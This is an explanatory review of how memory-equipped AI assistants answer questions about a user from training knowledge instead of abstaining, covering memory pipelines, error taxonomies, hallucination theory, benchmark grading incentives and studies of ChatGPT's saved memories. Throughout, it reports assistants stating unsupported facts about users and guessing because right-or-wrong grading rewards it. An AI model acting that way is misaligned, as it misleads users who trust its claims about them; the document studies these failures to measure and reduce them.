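# Parametric knowledge intrusion in personalised question answering: when a model answers a question about a user from world knowledge instead of abstaining

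## What the failure is and how a personal memory system works

Parametric intrusion is an error made by AI assistants that keep a memory of their user. When the user asks about something that is not in the memory, the assistant gives an answer that its language model learned in training instead of saying that it does not know. In an example from *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an assistant is asked about the user's favourite book, a search of the stored memories finds nothing relevant, and the model names *Atomic Habits*, a self-help book. The example was written as an illustration for an automated grader and is not a logged answer from a real assistant. The answer looks reasonable because millions of people own the book, and nothing in the reply would warn a reader that the assistant had no information about this user's tastes.

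Such an answer comes from parametric knowledge, which is what a model learned in training and holds in its weights (its parameters), as opposed to text in its prompt. Facts about the user should come from a personal memory system, which records facts about one person, retrieves them and gives them to the model when it answers. *From Human Memory to AI Memory* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's ChatGPT and Apple's Personal Context among the products with such a memory, alongside open-source packages such as Mem0. Researchers call a reply that the information is not available an abstention, which was the right response to the question about the book.

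### From a conversation to an answer

Ines, an invented user, has talked to an assistant for some months. She has told it that she works nights as a nurse, lives in Porto and reads on her breaks, but she has never mentioned what she reads. Ha and colleagues divide the process between her remarks and an answer into three stages: writing, retrieval and composition.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes how an open-source system, often used as a baseline in later studies, writes memories. After each exchange between Ines and the assistant, a language model reads the two new messages, the ten before them and a summary of the conversation so far, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system retrieves the ten most similar memories from its store, and the model picks one of four operations. It adds a fact that has no equivalent in the store ("works as a nurse"),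 updates an entry that the fact adds detail to ("on a children's ward"), deletes an entry that the fact contradicts (Ines has given up nursing), or leaves the store unchanged. The memories are stored as a list of short plain-text entries.

This stage misses many of the facts it should record. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu et al., 2025) compared the stores of several memory systems with annotated conversations. On the shorter of its two datasets, Mem0 had recorded 42.91% of the facts it should have, and MemOS, the best system, had recorded 74.07%. When the store has nothing on a subject, Ines may never have mentioned it, or the system may have failed to record it. The model that composes the answer cannot distinguish these cases.

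Retrieval begins when Ines asks a question. The usual method turns the question and every stored entry into vectors and takes the *k* entries whose vectors lie closest to the question's. This finds entries by topic, but some questions need a different kind of search. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory assistant, sorts the questions from a pilot by the kind of search that resolves them. "What was the tablet called?" needs a match on exact words, because rare proper names lie far from their neighbours in the vector space. "What did she say yesterday" needs a search by speaker and time. No search should succeed for the final class of questions, and the assistant must abstain from answering them.

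However, a search for the closest *k* entries returns entries even when none are relevant, unless the system's builders have set a minimum similarity, as Chhikara and colleagues do in a graph-based variant of Mem0. When Ines asks about her favourite book, a system without a minimum returns the nearest entries it has, perhaps including the one about reading on her breaks.

In the composition stage, the system puts the question and the retrieved entries into a prompt, and a language model writes the reply. In *According to Me* (2026), a retriever *R* selects evidence *E* = *R*(*q*, *M*) for a question *q* from a memory store *M*, and an answerer *A* produces the answer *A*(*q*, *E*). Because *A* is a pretrained language model, it has not only these two inputs but also a great deal of knowledge about books, cities and nurses stored in its weights. When *E* contains nothing on the question, whether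 *A* abstains or gives a book title depends on the model's training and instructions.

### Memory as text and memory as weights

Ines's memory so far consists of text. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) says that two forms of text memory dominate deployed systems, a memory file that goes into the prompt and a store from which the system retrieves entries at question time. The alternative is to write the facts into the model. The standard method is to train a per-user adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), on one person's history. The adapter is a small set of extra weights attached to a base model whose own weights stay frozen.

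Training an adapter makes "Porto" a likely reply to a question about Ines's city, without storing an entry that reads "lives in Porto". Li objects that the effect of this training isn't confined to the fact being learned. The adapter takes part in every computation the model performs, so training it on the name of a user's cardiologist also disturbs how the model handles unrelated text. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) raises a more practical difficulty. Memory in weights is harder to inspect and edit than a text store, which an engineer can open to correct or remove an entry.

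The two arrangements also differ in the evidence they give the model that a fact is missing. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (Deng, 2026) compared them on the same fifty simulated users, using questions about facts in a user's history ("What city does this person currently live in?") and facts left out of it ("Has this person ever mentioned a peanut allergy?"). With retrieval, the model can recognise that the passages in its prompt are irrelevant to the question and can be instructed to abstain when they are. An adapter provides no comparable signal.

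Adapters also complicate the terminology. Wu and colleagues use "parametric memory" for anything in the weights, which covers both Ines's adapter and the model's knowledge of bestsellers. The two need separate names because the adapter holds facts about Ines, while parametric knowledge comes from other people's text.

### The definition and its earlier name

Ha and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistakes in memory systems: factuality errors, where the conversation contains the right answer but the system gives a different one, and unverifiability errors, where the history holds too little evidence for any answer but the system answers anyway. They define `parametric_memory_intrusion` as a kind of unverifiability error in which the retrieved context is empty, irrelevant or insufficient and the model answers from its pretrained knowledge instead, treating a question about one person as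 a question about the world in general. This definition comes from the instructions to their judge model, a language model (here OpenAI's GPT-5.2) that labels other models' answers.

The category was previously called `parametric_knowledge_override`. According to a note in the instructions, it was renamed to emphasise that the model's parameters are a distinct memory source, which the system does not control and which contaminates personal memory retrieval. The old name suggests that the training conflicts with the record and overrides it, but in the book example the record contains nothing to override.

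The older idea still appears in the paper's table of error types, which describes the same category as reliance on pretrained knowledge "overriding relevant context". This conflicts with the wording in the judge's instructions. If the context had contained the answer, the mistake would count as a factuality error, but the table lists the category under unverifiability. The wording in the judge's instructions is consistent with that classification, and the judge applied that wording.

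### Errors that look much the same

The judge reaches the label by elimination. It first checks whether the unsupported answer could have come from the memory store, then whether it could have come from the retrieved entries, and it considers the answering model only if neither could be the source. If the writing stage had put "favourite book: *Atomic Habits*" into the store with no basis in the conversation, the judge would therefore record a fabricated memory, although the title came from the same training data. Such cases may be common, since Ha and colleagues placed 97.7% of their unverifiability errors at the writing stage.

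Four other categories are easy to confuse with intrusion. The examples are those of Ha and colleagues.

| Question about the user | Retrieved memories | Answer given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite book? | Nothing relevant | *Atomic Habits* | Parametric intrusion |
| How many siblings? | None | Two | Failure to notice that the question is unanswerable |
| Prefers remote work? | Mentioned that commuting takes time | Yes, strongly | Invented chain of reasoning |
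| Blood type? | Exercises regularly; had a check-up last year | O positive | Irrelevant memories taken for support |
| Which medication? | Manages a chronic condition | Metformin daily | Partial memory stretched too far |

In the siblings case, the model gives a number without detecting that it has no evidence for one. In the remote-work case, it makes up the intermediate steps, turning a remark about commuting into a dislike of commuting and then into a preference for working at home. The blood type and medication claims both start from retrieved entries, but only the medication claim has some support, because a chronic condition makes it likely that the user takes some medication, while a check-up implies nothing about blood type.

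The categories are less distinct than they look in the table. None of the retrieved entries mentions O positive or metformin. O positive is the most common blood type in many countries and metformin is a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, so the content of both answers probably came from training, as the book title did. The labels record what prompted the model to answer, not where the content came from.

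Intrusion and failure to notice an unanswerable question are the two most similar labels, so the judge uses a tiebreaker. It labels an answer intrusion if the answer resembles a well-known general fact, and failure to notice if it has no recognisable factual basis. This rule is easy to apply to *Atomic Habits* but hard to apply to many other answers. A model that says a user has two siblings may be relying on a population prior learned from text about many families, which is a guess about one person based on what is likely for people in general. An obscure novel given as Ines's favourite would look like a fabrication, even if the title had appeared in the model's training data.

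The judge is given only the text of one answer, not the computation that produced it. Ha and colleagues require the judge to state its confidence and name the runner-up category, and their human validation found 93% agreement with the detailed labels. But agreement on what an answer resembles doesn't establish where it came from. If an assistant with empty records names the same few bestsellers to many users, the repetition is evidence of a population prior that no single reply could provide.

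An assistant should abstain in all five cases in the table, so it does not need to tell them apart to behave well. The blurred boundary matters more for measurement, because an overall drop in unverifiability errors is encouraging but does not show that intrusions have become rarer.

### Which questions call for abstention

Whether an assistant should answer from world knowledge depends on the question. It should be able to name the capital of Portugal even if the user has never mentioned it. *Memory Type Varies* (2026) distinguishes personal semantic memory (lasting facts about someone's identity, habits and preferences) from general semantic memory (facts about the world that are not specific to any individual).

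An assistant can answer some questions only from the record. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) tested four models on 1,000 questions about users' preferences, such as "What multi-course dining style do I enjoy?", without any conversation history, and every model scored below 3%. Deng's base model, also without any history, correctly answered 3.3% of the questions about facts that the histories contained. World knowledge rarely gives the right answer to such questions, so the assistant should abstain every time the record is empty.

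Other questions need both the record and world knowledge. Li's running example is a user called Maya, whose record includes a severe penicillin allergy. If Maya asks whether she can take amoxicillin, the assistant must find the allergy in her record and know from training that amoxicillin is a penicillin. *MemMark* (2026) counts 96 of these mixed questions among the 1,986 in LoCoMo, a benchmark built on ten long conversations. *MemStrata* (2026) instructs the model that, for mixed questions, it may draw on general knowledge but must ground personal facts, preferences and dates in the conversation, not invent missing ones, and distinguish inference from explicit fact.

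Intrusion can enter a mixed answer through an unstated assumption about the user. *ColaBench* (2026) reports a question about access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. Both systems tested answered the access question correctly but then assessed the user's personal risk as though the user took opioids. The user had discussed opioids, but this does not establish that they took them. A sound answer would have explained what applies if the user takes opioids and what applies if they do not. On mixed questions, a gap in the record often calls for a conditional answer rather than a refusal.

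Questions about the world alone, such as the one about Portugal's capital, do not involve the record, so an empty memory is no reason to decline them. A question's topic does not reliably show which kind of question it is. For example, *Atomic Habits* is an intrusion as a reply to "What is my favourite book?" but an ordinary suggestion as a reply to "What should I read next?"

### Four outcomes

Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention as the refusal to answer a query. They treat it as a matter of degree, with partial abstention for replies that decline and then guess. Most of their measures set the degrees aside and sort each response into a grid, which for personal questions looks like this:

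| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory supports an answer | Correct answer (*N*₁) | Wrong answer (*N*₂) | Over-abstention (*N*₃) |
| Memory does not support one | Does not occur | Wrong answer (*N*₄) | Correct abstention (*N*₅) |

Intrusions fall in *N*₄. The empty cell means that a lucky guess gets no credit, because even if Ines does love *Atomic Habits*, the assistant had no grounds for naming it.

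Several rates can be calculated from the grid. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses the abstention rate, *N*₅ / (*N*₄ + *N*₅), and the over-abstention rate, *N*₃ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₃). Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct, *N*₁ / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + *N*₄).

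Suppose Ines asks 100 questions, of which her memory supports 80. The assistant answers 60 of those correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines 12. Of the 20 unsupported questions, it declines 11 and makes up answers to 9. Its abstention rate is 55% (11 of 20), its over-abstention rate is 15% (12 of 80), its coverage is 77% (77 of 100) and its selective accuracy is about 78% (60 of 77). An assistant that declined every question would commit no intrusions and have an abstention rate of 100%, but its over-abstention rate would also be 100%, so the two rates need to be read together. The names also vary between studies. Wen and colleagues use "abstention rate" for the share of all questions that a system declines, which is 23% in this example.

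The grid doesn't specify whether "memory" means what the user said or what the system stored. Suppose Ines did once name her favourite book, but the writing stage failed to store it. The model that composes the answer finds nothing and abstains, which is right given what it has. A grader who compares the reply with the store would count it as a correct abstention, while one who compares it with the conversation would count it as an over-abstention. Chen and colleagues, who score answers as correct, hallucinated or omitted, would count an omission because they judge the whole system against what the user said.

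## Why a model guesses about a user and why the guess counts as contamination

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of documents. These documents contain nothing about Ines's reading, but many other people name their favourite books in them, so the model can learn how often readers name each title. If asked for Ines's favourite book when the memory stored about her is empty, the model can either abstain or answer from this population prior.

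### Facts that no pattern predicts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of why models state falsehoods of this kind. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

They call a birthday an arbitrary fact because nothing else about a person predicts it. A model can work out the grammar of a new sentence from patterns in other sentences, but to know a date of birth it must have seen the date itself. In the formal version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the other answers. The training text contains no errors and may include "I don't know" replies.

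The proof compares producing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can serve as such a judge if one accepts the answers to which it gives a probability above a set threshold and rejects the rest. Suppose a question has *v* valid replies and *w* wrong ones. If the model misjudges a share *m* of an even mixture of valid statements and random errors, its own error rate *e* satisfies

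*e* ≥ 2*m* − *v*/*w* − *δ*.

The last term measures a form of miscalibration, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the answers above the threshold and their actual share of the training text. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates and at most two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know"), so *v*/*w* is also tiny. If the date never appeared in the training text, the model gives all 365 dates a similar low probability and rejects the true one along with the rest. It therefore misclassifies about half of the mixture, which puts the lower bound on its error rate close to 100%.

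Another theorem in the paper covers facts that the training text rarely mentions. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom make mistakes about capital cities, which the text repeats many times. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already proved a bound for calibrated models, but it did not cover prompts or the option of abstaining.

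The theorem does not exactly fit the question about Ines's favourite book. It assumes each question has one right answer, whereas the right answer to "What is my favourite book?" depends on who asks, and Kalai and colleagues set aside errors that depend on context outside the prompt. Favourite books are also less evenly spread than birthdays, so naming a bestseller is a better guess than naming a random date. The theorem therefore doesn't supply an intrusion rate for memory systems, but it does suggest that an intrusion will most likely be a popular answer, because a model fitted to many people's replies learns how common each reply is. That would explain why the wrong answer in the example is *Atomic Habits* and not an obscure novel.

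### Why the guess survives later training

These bounds apply to a model that has only been pretrained. Developers then train it further, partly to reduce such errors, and the bounds do not rule out success. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, points out that hallucination is avoidable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because of how researchers grade them. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know", so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded this way, while the tenth gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores, so a method that makes a model abstain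 more can appear to make it worse.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

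The argument also applies to assistants that search a memory before answering. If the search finds nothing useful, a guess can still earn a point under right-or-wrong grading, while an abstention cannot. A benchmark that graded personal questions only on accuracy would reward an assistant for naming *Atomic Habits* to every user with an empty record, because a few of them would love the book.

This argument about incentives does not prove that any particular model guesses for this reason, but an experiment in the 2026 paper partly supports it. The researchers appended the scoring rule to each of 4,326 SimpleQA questions and gave them to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for an error rose, so their guessing did respond to incentives. But when the penalty was three or nine points, all four scored below zero and would have done better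 by declining every question, so they were also overconfident. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found that ten models leaned towards answering 27% of unanswerable questions on average, even though their internal states carried information that the questions were unanswerable.

### When a guess pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away *c* points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected score from giving it is

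*p* − *c*(1 − *p*).

Guessing pays when this is above 0, which means *p* > *c*(1 − *p*). Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *c*) > *c*, and so the rule is

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 4 above 80%. Most benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, with no penalty for errors, so guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above zero. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*, Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for each error. For a threshold of 75%, the formula gives a penalty of 3, which matches the 2026 version of their paper, but the 2025 version lists 2.

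Two examples with illustrative probabilities show how the rule applies to personal questions. Ines asks for her favourite book, and the most likely title has *p* = 0.03. She also asks whether she owns a phone, which she has never mentioned, and "yes" has *p* = 0.97.

| Penalty *c* | Guess only if *p* exceeds | Expected score, book (*p* = 0.03) | Expected score, phone (*p* = 0.97) |
|---|---|---|---|
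| 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.80 | −3.85 | 0.85 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −8.70 | 0.70 |

Guessing the book improves the expected score only while the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.03. A model with accurate confidence would therefore abstain rather than name *Atomic Habits* if wrong answers carried even a very mild penalty.

The same model would still tell Ines that she owns a phone. It is well calibrated, since it would be right about 97 users in 100, and the expected score favours answering at every penalty in the table. But the record contains nothing about a phone, so the answer is a parametric intrusion. A grader would need a penalty above 32 to prevent it. At that level the assistant should also decline any question on which it is 95% confident, including many whose answers Ines's memory supports, which would lead to widespread over-abstention.

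A confidence threshold therefore can't exclude intrusion. An assistant also needs a rule about sources, so that it states a fact about the user only if the record supports that fact and the assistant is confident enough in it. General facts, such as the capital of Portugal, don't need support from the record.

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) built such a condition into a scoring rule. It tested three commercial systems that answer from a collection of documents, using 1,000 factual questions and a penalty of 4. The collection did not contain the answers to 18 of the questions, and any answer to these scored −4, even a correct one. The expected score for answering one of them is therefore −4 whatever the value of *p*, so greater confidence does not improve it.

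The three systems were almost equally accurate when they answered, at 97.0% to 98.0%, but they differed greatly on the 18 questions without support, each asked three times. CustomGPT.ai's system answered in 16.7% of these trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to separate the two lowest rates. The questions also concerned public facts, for which a model's weights often contain the right answer. Still, the gap between Google's system and the other two is far too large to be chance, and overall accuracy did not reveal it.

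### How a guess contaminates a personal memory

Ha and colleagues usually use "contamination" to mean the mixing of different types of memory. In their example, the memory store holds a remark that a friend of the user took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system turns this into a general entry saying that ibuprofen is effective for headaches, and loses the warning that it can trigger symptoms in people with asthma. The note in their judge's instructions extends the term to knowledge from pretraining. That extension needs its own justification, because knowledge in the model's weights, such as a bestseller list, is not an entry in a user's memory store.

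The weights act as a second memory that Ines never wrote to. If she says she has never read *Atomic Habits*, the assistant can add her correction to the text store, but it has no entry to delete from the weights, because many documents about other people together made the title likely.

The wording of the answer also doesn't show whether it came from the store or from the model's world knowledge. A user who has received ten correct answers from the store has good reason to trust the eleventh, and will trust it even if the model guessed.

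Often the user cannot check the answer either. *REMORA* makes this point about people with failing memories. Someone who doubts an assistant's claim about history can consult another source, but there is usually no other source for what a relative said in the user's kitchen. The user would normally check such a claim against their own memory, but they have the assistant because their memory is weak. *REMORA* concludes that an invented answer is "not a degraded answer but a corrupted memory", because the user will act on it as fact. The argument is weaker for healthy users asking about their tastes, since Ines would notice that the assistant had named the wrong book. It still applies to her when she asks about something she has forgotten, such as the dose a doctor mentioned in passing, and many of the questions people ask a memory assistant are about things they have forgotten.

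Finally, the guess may enter the store. At the writing stage, Mem0 reads the assistant's own reply along with other messages. If the extraction model takes that reply as evidence about the user, it adds "favourite book: *Atomic Habits*" to Ines's list. The next search finds this false entry and places it in the prompt. The title now has apparent support, so even an assistant that follows the rule about sources will repeat it, and a grader who compares the reply with the store will mark it correct.

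Ha and colleagues describe the general risk that a system, once it has written unsupported content to memory, can retrieve and reuse it repeatedly. They traced 97.7% of unverifiability errors to the writing stage, and found that in 66.6% of unverifiability errors, weakly supported memories made an unanswerable question look answerable. Neither figure separates an assistant's earlier guesses from other extraction mistakes. Because of how these systems work, a guess can become a stored fact, but how often this happens is unknown.

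### Objections

A guess contaminates the answers a user receives even if it is never saved and the store stays unchanged. Ines sees only the answers, and what she receives as her memory now mixes her own statements with other people's habits, with nothing to separate them. Do Rosario and colleagues likewise count an unsupported answer as a violation, although their document collections stayed intact. Saving the guess is more serious because it can then spoil every later reply on the subject instead of just one, so the word "contamination" fits saved guesses best.

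A guess about a user is a fault even when it is right, because the model presents a fact about people in general as a fact about that user. Ines almost certainly owns a phone, and an assistant that refused to assume so would be tiresome. It can still use that knowledge without asserting anything about her, for instance by saying that she has not mentioned a phone but that most people have one.

The errors of a population prior also all fall on people who differ from the majority, here the three users in a hundred without a phone, which is not visible in the average. A personal memory is useful largely because it records such differences, and an assistant that fills gaps with the most common answer overlooks them for the people who depend on that memory most.

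A correct guess is also poor evidence that the next one will be correct. Google's system answered 53 questions that its documents did not cover and got 33 (62%) right, compared with 97.0% across all the questions it answered. According to do Rosario and colleagues, such correct answers identify the systems that will fabricate when the weights hold nothing useful. For personal questions the weights usually hold very little, as the scores of around 3% without any history showed.

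The strongest objection is that an assistant needs its world knowledge to see which memories matter. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces InMind, a benchmark built around such cases. In one, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and, many conversations later, asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, so the allergy should change the answer, but the request mentions neither nuts nor allergies. In another, a cat owner asks whether lilies would make a good centrepiece, and many lilies are toxic to cats. The fact that connects the memory to the question appears in neither, so it has to come from the model's weights.

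The benchmark has 125 tasks of this kind. For each one, the researchers placed the personal fact in the middle of a long series of conversations and later asked two questions, one that asked for the fact directly and one that depended on it. The memory systems recalled the facts well when asked directly, and one recalled every fact. On the indirect questions, six memory systems got at most 14.4% right, and a plain search over the raw conversations got 16.0%. When the researchers put the personal fact in the prompt, the same answering model, GPT-5-mini, got 84.0%.

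The gap shows that the model had the necessary world knowledge and that retrieval failed to find the memory. Task selection accounts for part of the gap's size, since the researchers discarded 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks because the memory too obviously resembled the question. In everyday use, many relevant memories resemble the question, so search will find them more often than it did here.

The model can use what it knows about almonds, but its claims about the user must still come from the record. As with Maya's question about amoxicillin, the record supplies the allergy and world knowledge explains why it matters. If the model took the allergy from its weights too, that would be an intrusion.

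A model can sometimes answer well even when the memory is missing. The plain search that scored 16.0% put the personal fact in the prompt in only 6.4% of the 125 tasks, so in at least 12 tasks the model gave a suitable answer without seeing the fact. Li and colleagues do not explain these successes, but a natural explanation is that the model added general warnings, such as a note that the recipe contains nuts. Such a warning comes entirely from parametric knowledge, but it is not an intrusion because it makes no claim about the user.

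### When personal history distorts facts

Mixing the two sources also causes the opposite error, in which the user's record changes the answer to a question about the world. For example, if Ines asked where a certain Portuguese poet was born, the assistant could wrongly answer "Porto" because her record mentions that city. Without the record, it might have answered correctly. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) study such errors in *When Personalization Misleads*, defining them as cases where a model answers a question correctly without the user's history and wrongly with it.

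Their benchmark, PFQABench, pairs 500 simulated users with 500 questions about their histories and 500 factual questions that need several steps of reasoning. They tested three small open models, each with four ways of supplying the history, such as inserting retrieved conversations or a summary of the user. With the history in the prompt, accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 8.8% to 40.4%. When the researchers suppressed the history's influence inside the model, accuracy rose to at least 75% in eleven of the twelve combinations, which shows that the models had stored many of the answers. All three models also became less accurate on factual questions as the researchers added more history to the prompt.

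Researchers simulated how this might affect someone learning from an assistant. Small language models played students and questioned a larger model, their teacher, about facts they did not know. Students whose teacher had a user's history in its prompt were on average 10.5% less accurate than students whose teacher had no history. Some of the difference may come from shorter explanations, because the researchers told the teacher with the history to answer concisely and the other to explain in detail, step by step.

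PFQABench shows that the effect exists and can be large, but it overstates how often users would encounter it. It selects factual questions that resemble a user's past conversations but that those conversations cannot answer. Its prompts also tell the models to answer from the chat history, so a model that followed this instruction closely was bound to fail on these questions.

To stop intrusions, a developer might tell the model to "answer only from the user's history". This works for "What is my favourite book?" but stops the model from using general knowledge to answer "Where was this poet born?" Telling it to rely on general knowledge whenever the history seems thin lets it answer the question about the poet, but encourages it to guess *Atomic Habits* as the user's favourite book. A single setting that makes the model rely more or less on general knowledge can only trade one error for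 the other.

Keeping the two sources separate does not work either, because the macaron question needs both. Li and colleagues closed much of the gap in InMind by keeping a simple user profile in the prompt at all times, which raised the score to 68.8%. But such a profile would also be there when the user asks about poets, and Sun and colleagues found that factual accuracy fell as more history entered the prompt. The two studies used different models and questions, so they do not establish how large the conflict would be in one system.

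An assistant can separate how it uses each source within an answer. When a user asks for a macaron recipe, the assistant should check the user's record for allergies and draw on its training for the ingredients. If the record mentions no allergy, it can give the recipe and note that it contains almonds, without telling the user that she can safely eat them.

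## What traced errors and public complaints show

In the study where they named parametric intrusion, Ha and colleagues also drew a random sample of 300 wrong answers given by existing memory systems on the LoCoMo benchmark. They used GPT-5.2 as a judge to work out where each answer had gone wrong. At most a handful of the 300 can have been intrusions, but the order in which the judge applied its tests probably hid some.

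### How the judge traced the errors

For each wrong answer, the judge could compare the question, the retrieved entries, the whole memory store and the original conversation. It applied a fixed series of yes-or-no tests to assign the error to writing, retrieval or composition. The tests depended on whether the conversation contained the right answer.

Suppose Ines has said that she lives in Porto and the assistant answers "Lisbon". This is a factuality error, so the judge works backwards from the reply to find where "Porto" was lost. If the retrieved entries contain "Porto", a further test determines whether the cause was poor selection of entries (perhaps one about a holiday in Lisbon ranked higher) or poor reasoning by the answering model. If "Porto" is in the memory store but not among the retrieved entries, the search missed it. If it appears only in the conversation, the writing stage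 lost or distorted it.

Ines has never named a favourite book, so when the model answers *Atomic Habits*, the judge has no lost fact to look for and traces the title by elimination instead. If the title matches something in the store, the judge counts a writing error. If it matches something in the retrieved entries, the judge counts a retrieval error. If neither matches, the judge assigns the error to composition, the stage that includes intrusion.

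| | Factuality errors | Unverifiability errors |
|---|---|---|
| Most common stage | Retrieval (63.8%) | Writing (97.7%) |
| The other two stages together | 36.2% | 2.3% |
| Different types of memory interfered | 55.6% | 66.6% |

The last row comes from a separate annotation of whether lasting facts, single events, and habits or rules had interfered with one another. For example, an entry about a colleague lending Ines a crime novel describes a single event, but it could make a question about her lasting tastes look answerable.

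The 2.3% covers all unverifiability errors at retrieval and composition, and intrusion is only one of the five categories there. If all 300 answers had been unverifiability errors, 2.3% would be seven answers. The actual number is smaller because the sample also contained factuality errors, in a proportion that Ha and colleagues do not give. If 130 of the 300 had been unverifiability errors, for instance, three would have occurred outside the writing stage, and the true share of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 6.6%. Their written analysis does not count intrusions separately, so the number could be zero.

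Taken at face value, these results suggest that memory systems invent facts about users mainly because of something in the store, and seldom because the answering model falls back on world knowledge. The human check leaves some doubt, because reviewers disputed 7% of the judge's detailed labels, which is three times intrusion's share. Some of those disputes were probably between two labels in the same stage. But so few cases fall outside the writing stage that moving three or four of them could double intrusion's share or reduce it to zero.

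### Why the figure may be too low

The first test is very easy to pass because, under the instructions, the judge should trace an answer to the store if any entry "could plausibly be the source", and a loosely related entry is enough. Retrieved entries come from the store, so any answer the judge can trace to a retrieved entry can also be traced to the store. A judge that applied the first test literally would therefore never assign an unverifiability error to retrieval.

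The examples in the judge's instructions include the remote-work answer, which Ha and colleagues class as a composition error, and the metformin answer, which they class as a retrieval error. But the entry that prompted each answer would be in the store, so the first test would assign both errors to writing. The judge would then have to label each entry a fabrication or an unjustified inference, although the user did mention the commute and the condition. Some of the 97.7% therefore probably reflects the order of the tests.

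This affects intrusion more than the other categories, because the judge can assign that label only if nothing in the store is even loosely related to the answer. LoCoMo's conversations average about 26,000 tokens, so a store built from one will hold something on most of the subjects in the questions. If one entry records that Ines reads on her breaks, the judge could trace *Atomic Habits* to it, even though the entry supplied only the subject of reading and the title came from the model's training.

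World knowledge can also enter when a system writes memories. In one of the judge's examples, a system records that the user is a senior product manager at Google, although the conversation never mentions a job. In another, the user says that work has been stressful lately and the system records an anxiety disorder. The model that extracts memories is itself a pretrained language model, and in the Google example it could only have drawn the job title from its training. Both examples count as writing errors, which helps a developer find the component to repair, but it also means that the 97.7% includes errors whose content came from the weights.

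Ha and colleagues' tests of their own system, also called MEMGUARD, offer a rough check on the figure. The system stores facts, events and habits separately to reduce interference between them. If almost all invented answers start from faulty entries, a system that writes far fewer faulty entries should give far fewer invented answers. On HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, 89.53% of MEMGUARD's extracted memories were accurate, compared with 60.86% for Mem0. The share of faulty memories thus fell by almost three quarters, but the share of hallucinated answers fell only from 19.17% to 16.32%. Ha and colleagues explain that their method cleans up the memory but does not control how the model composes a reply.

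The comparison is loose because HaluMem's hallucinated answers include wrong answers to answerable questions, and because MEMGUARD ran on GPT-4.1-mini while Mem0 ran on the stronger GPT-4o. Another result supports the view that the errors come from the memory store. On LoCoMo's unanswerable questions, MEMGUARD responded correctly 89.46% of the time, compared with 68.83% for A-Mem, an earlier memory system using the same answering model. The two systems differ in both how they write memories and how they retrieve them, so better writing may account for only part of the difference.

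A sample containing only wrong answers also cannot show how often intrusions occur. That rate depends on how often people ask about things the assistant's memory does not cover, and benchmark designers choose how many such questions to include.

### What ChatGPT recorded about its users

Records from a commercial product confirm that the writing stage adds things users did not say. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about its users. The 80 participants, regular users mostly in Europe and the United States, obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. ChatGPT had saved memories about 65 of them.

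The researchers searched the message that preceded each memory for phrases such as "remember" and "note that", and found an explicit request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT saved the other 96% without being asked. The search may have missed requests worded differently, but probably too few to change the overall result.

A memory that ChatGPT saves without being asked can still be accurate. To find out how many went beyond what the user had said, Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each memory with the user's history and rate how well the history supported it. The counts here are approximate, calculated from the percentages.

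| Support in the user's history | Share | Memories |
|---|---|---|
| Stated directly or paraphrased | 77% | 1,580 |
| Logically inferred | 14% | 290 |
| Weakly supported | 5% | 100 |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% | 80 |

By this measure, 23% of the memories were inferences of some kind, and 9% had little or no support. One user asked for cheap meals that would give them more energy. ChatGPT recorded that they wanted to improve their energy levels by adjusting their diet, and GPT-4o rated this memory a logical inference. Another user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded "User likes Nirvana", which GPT-4o rated weakly supported.

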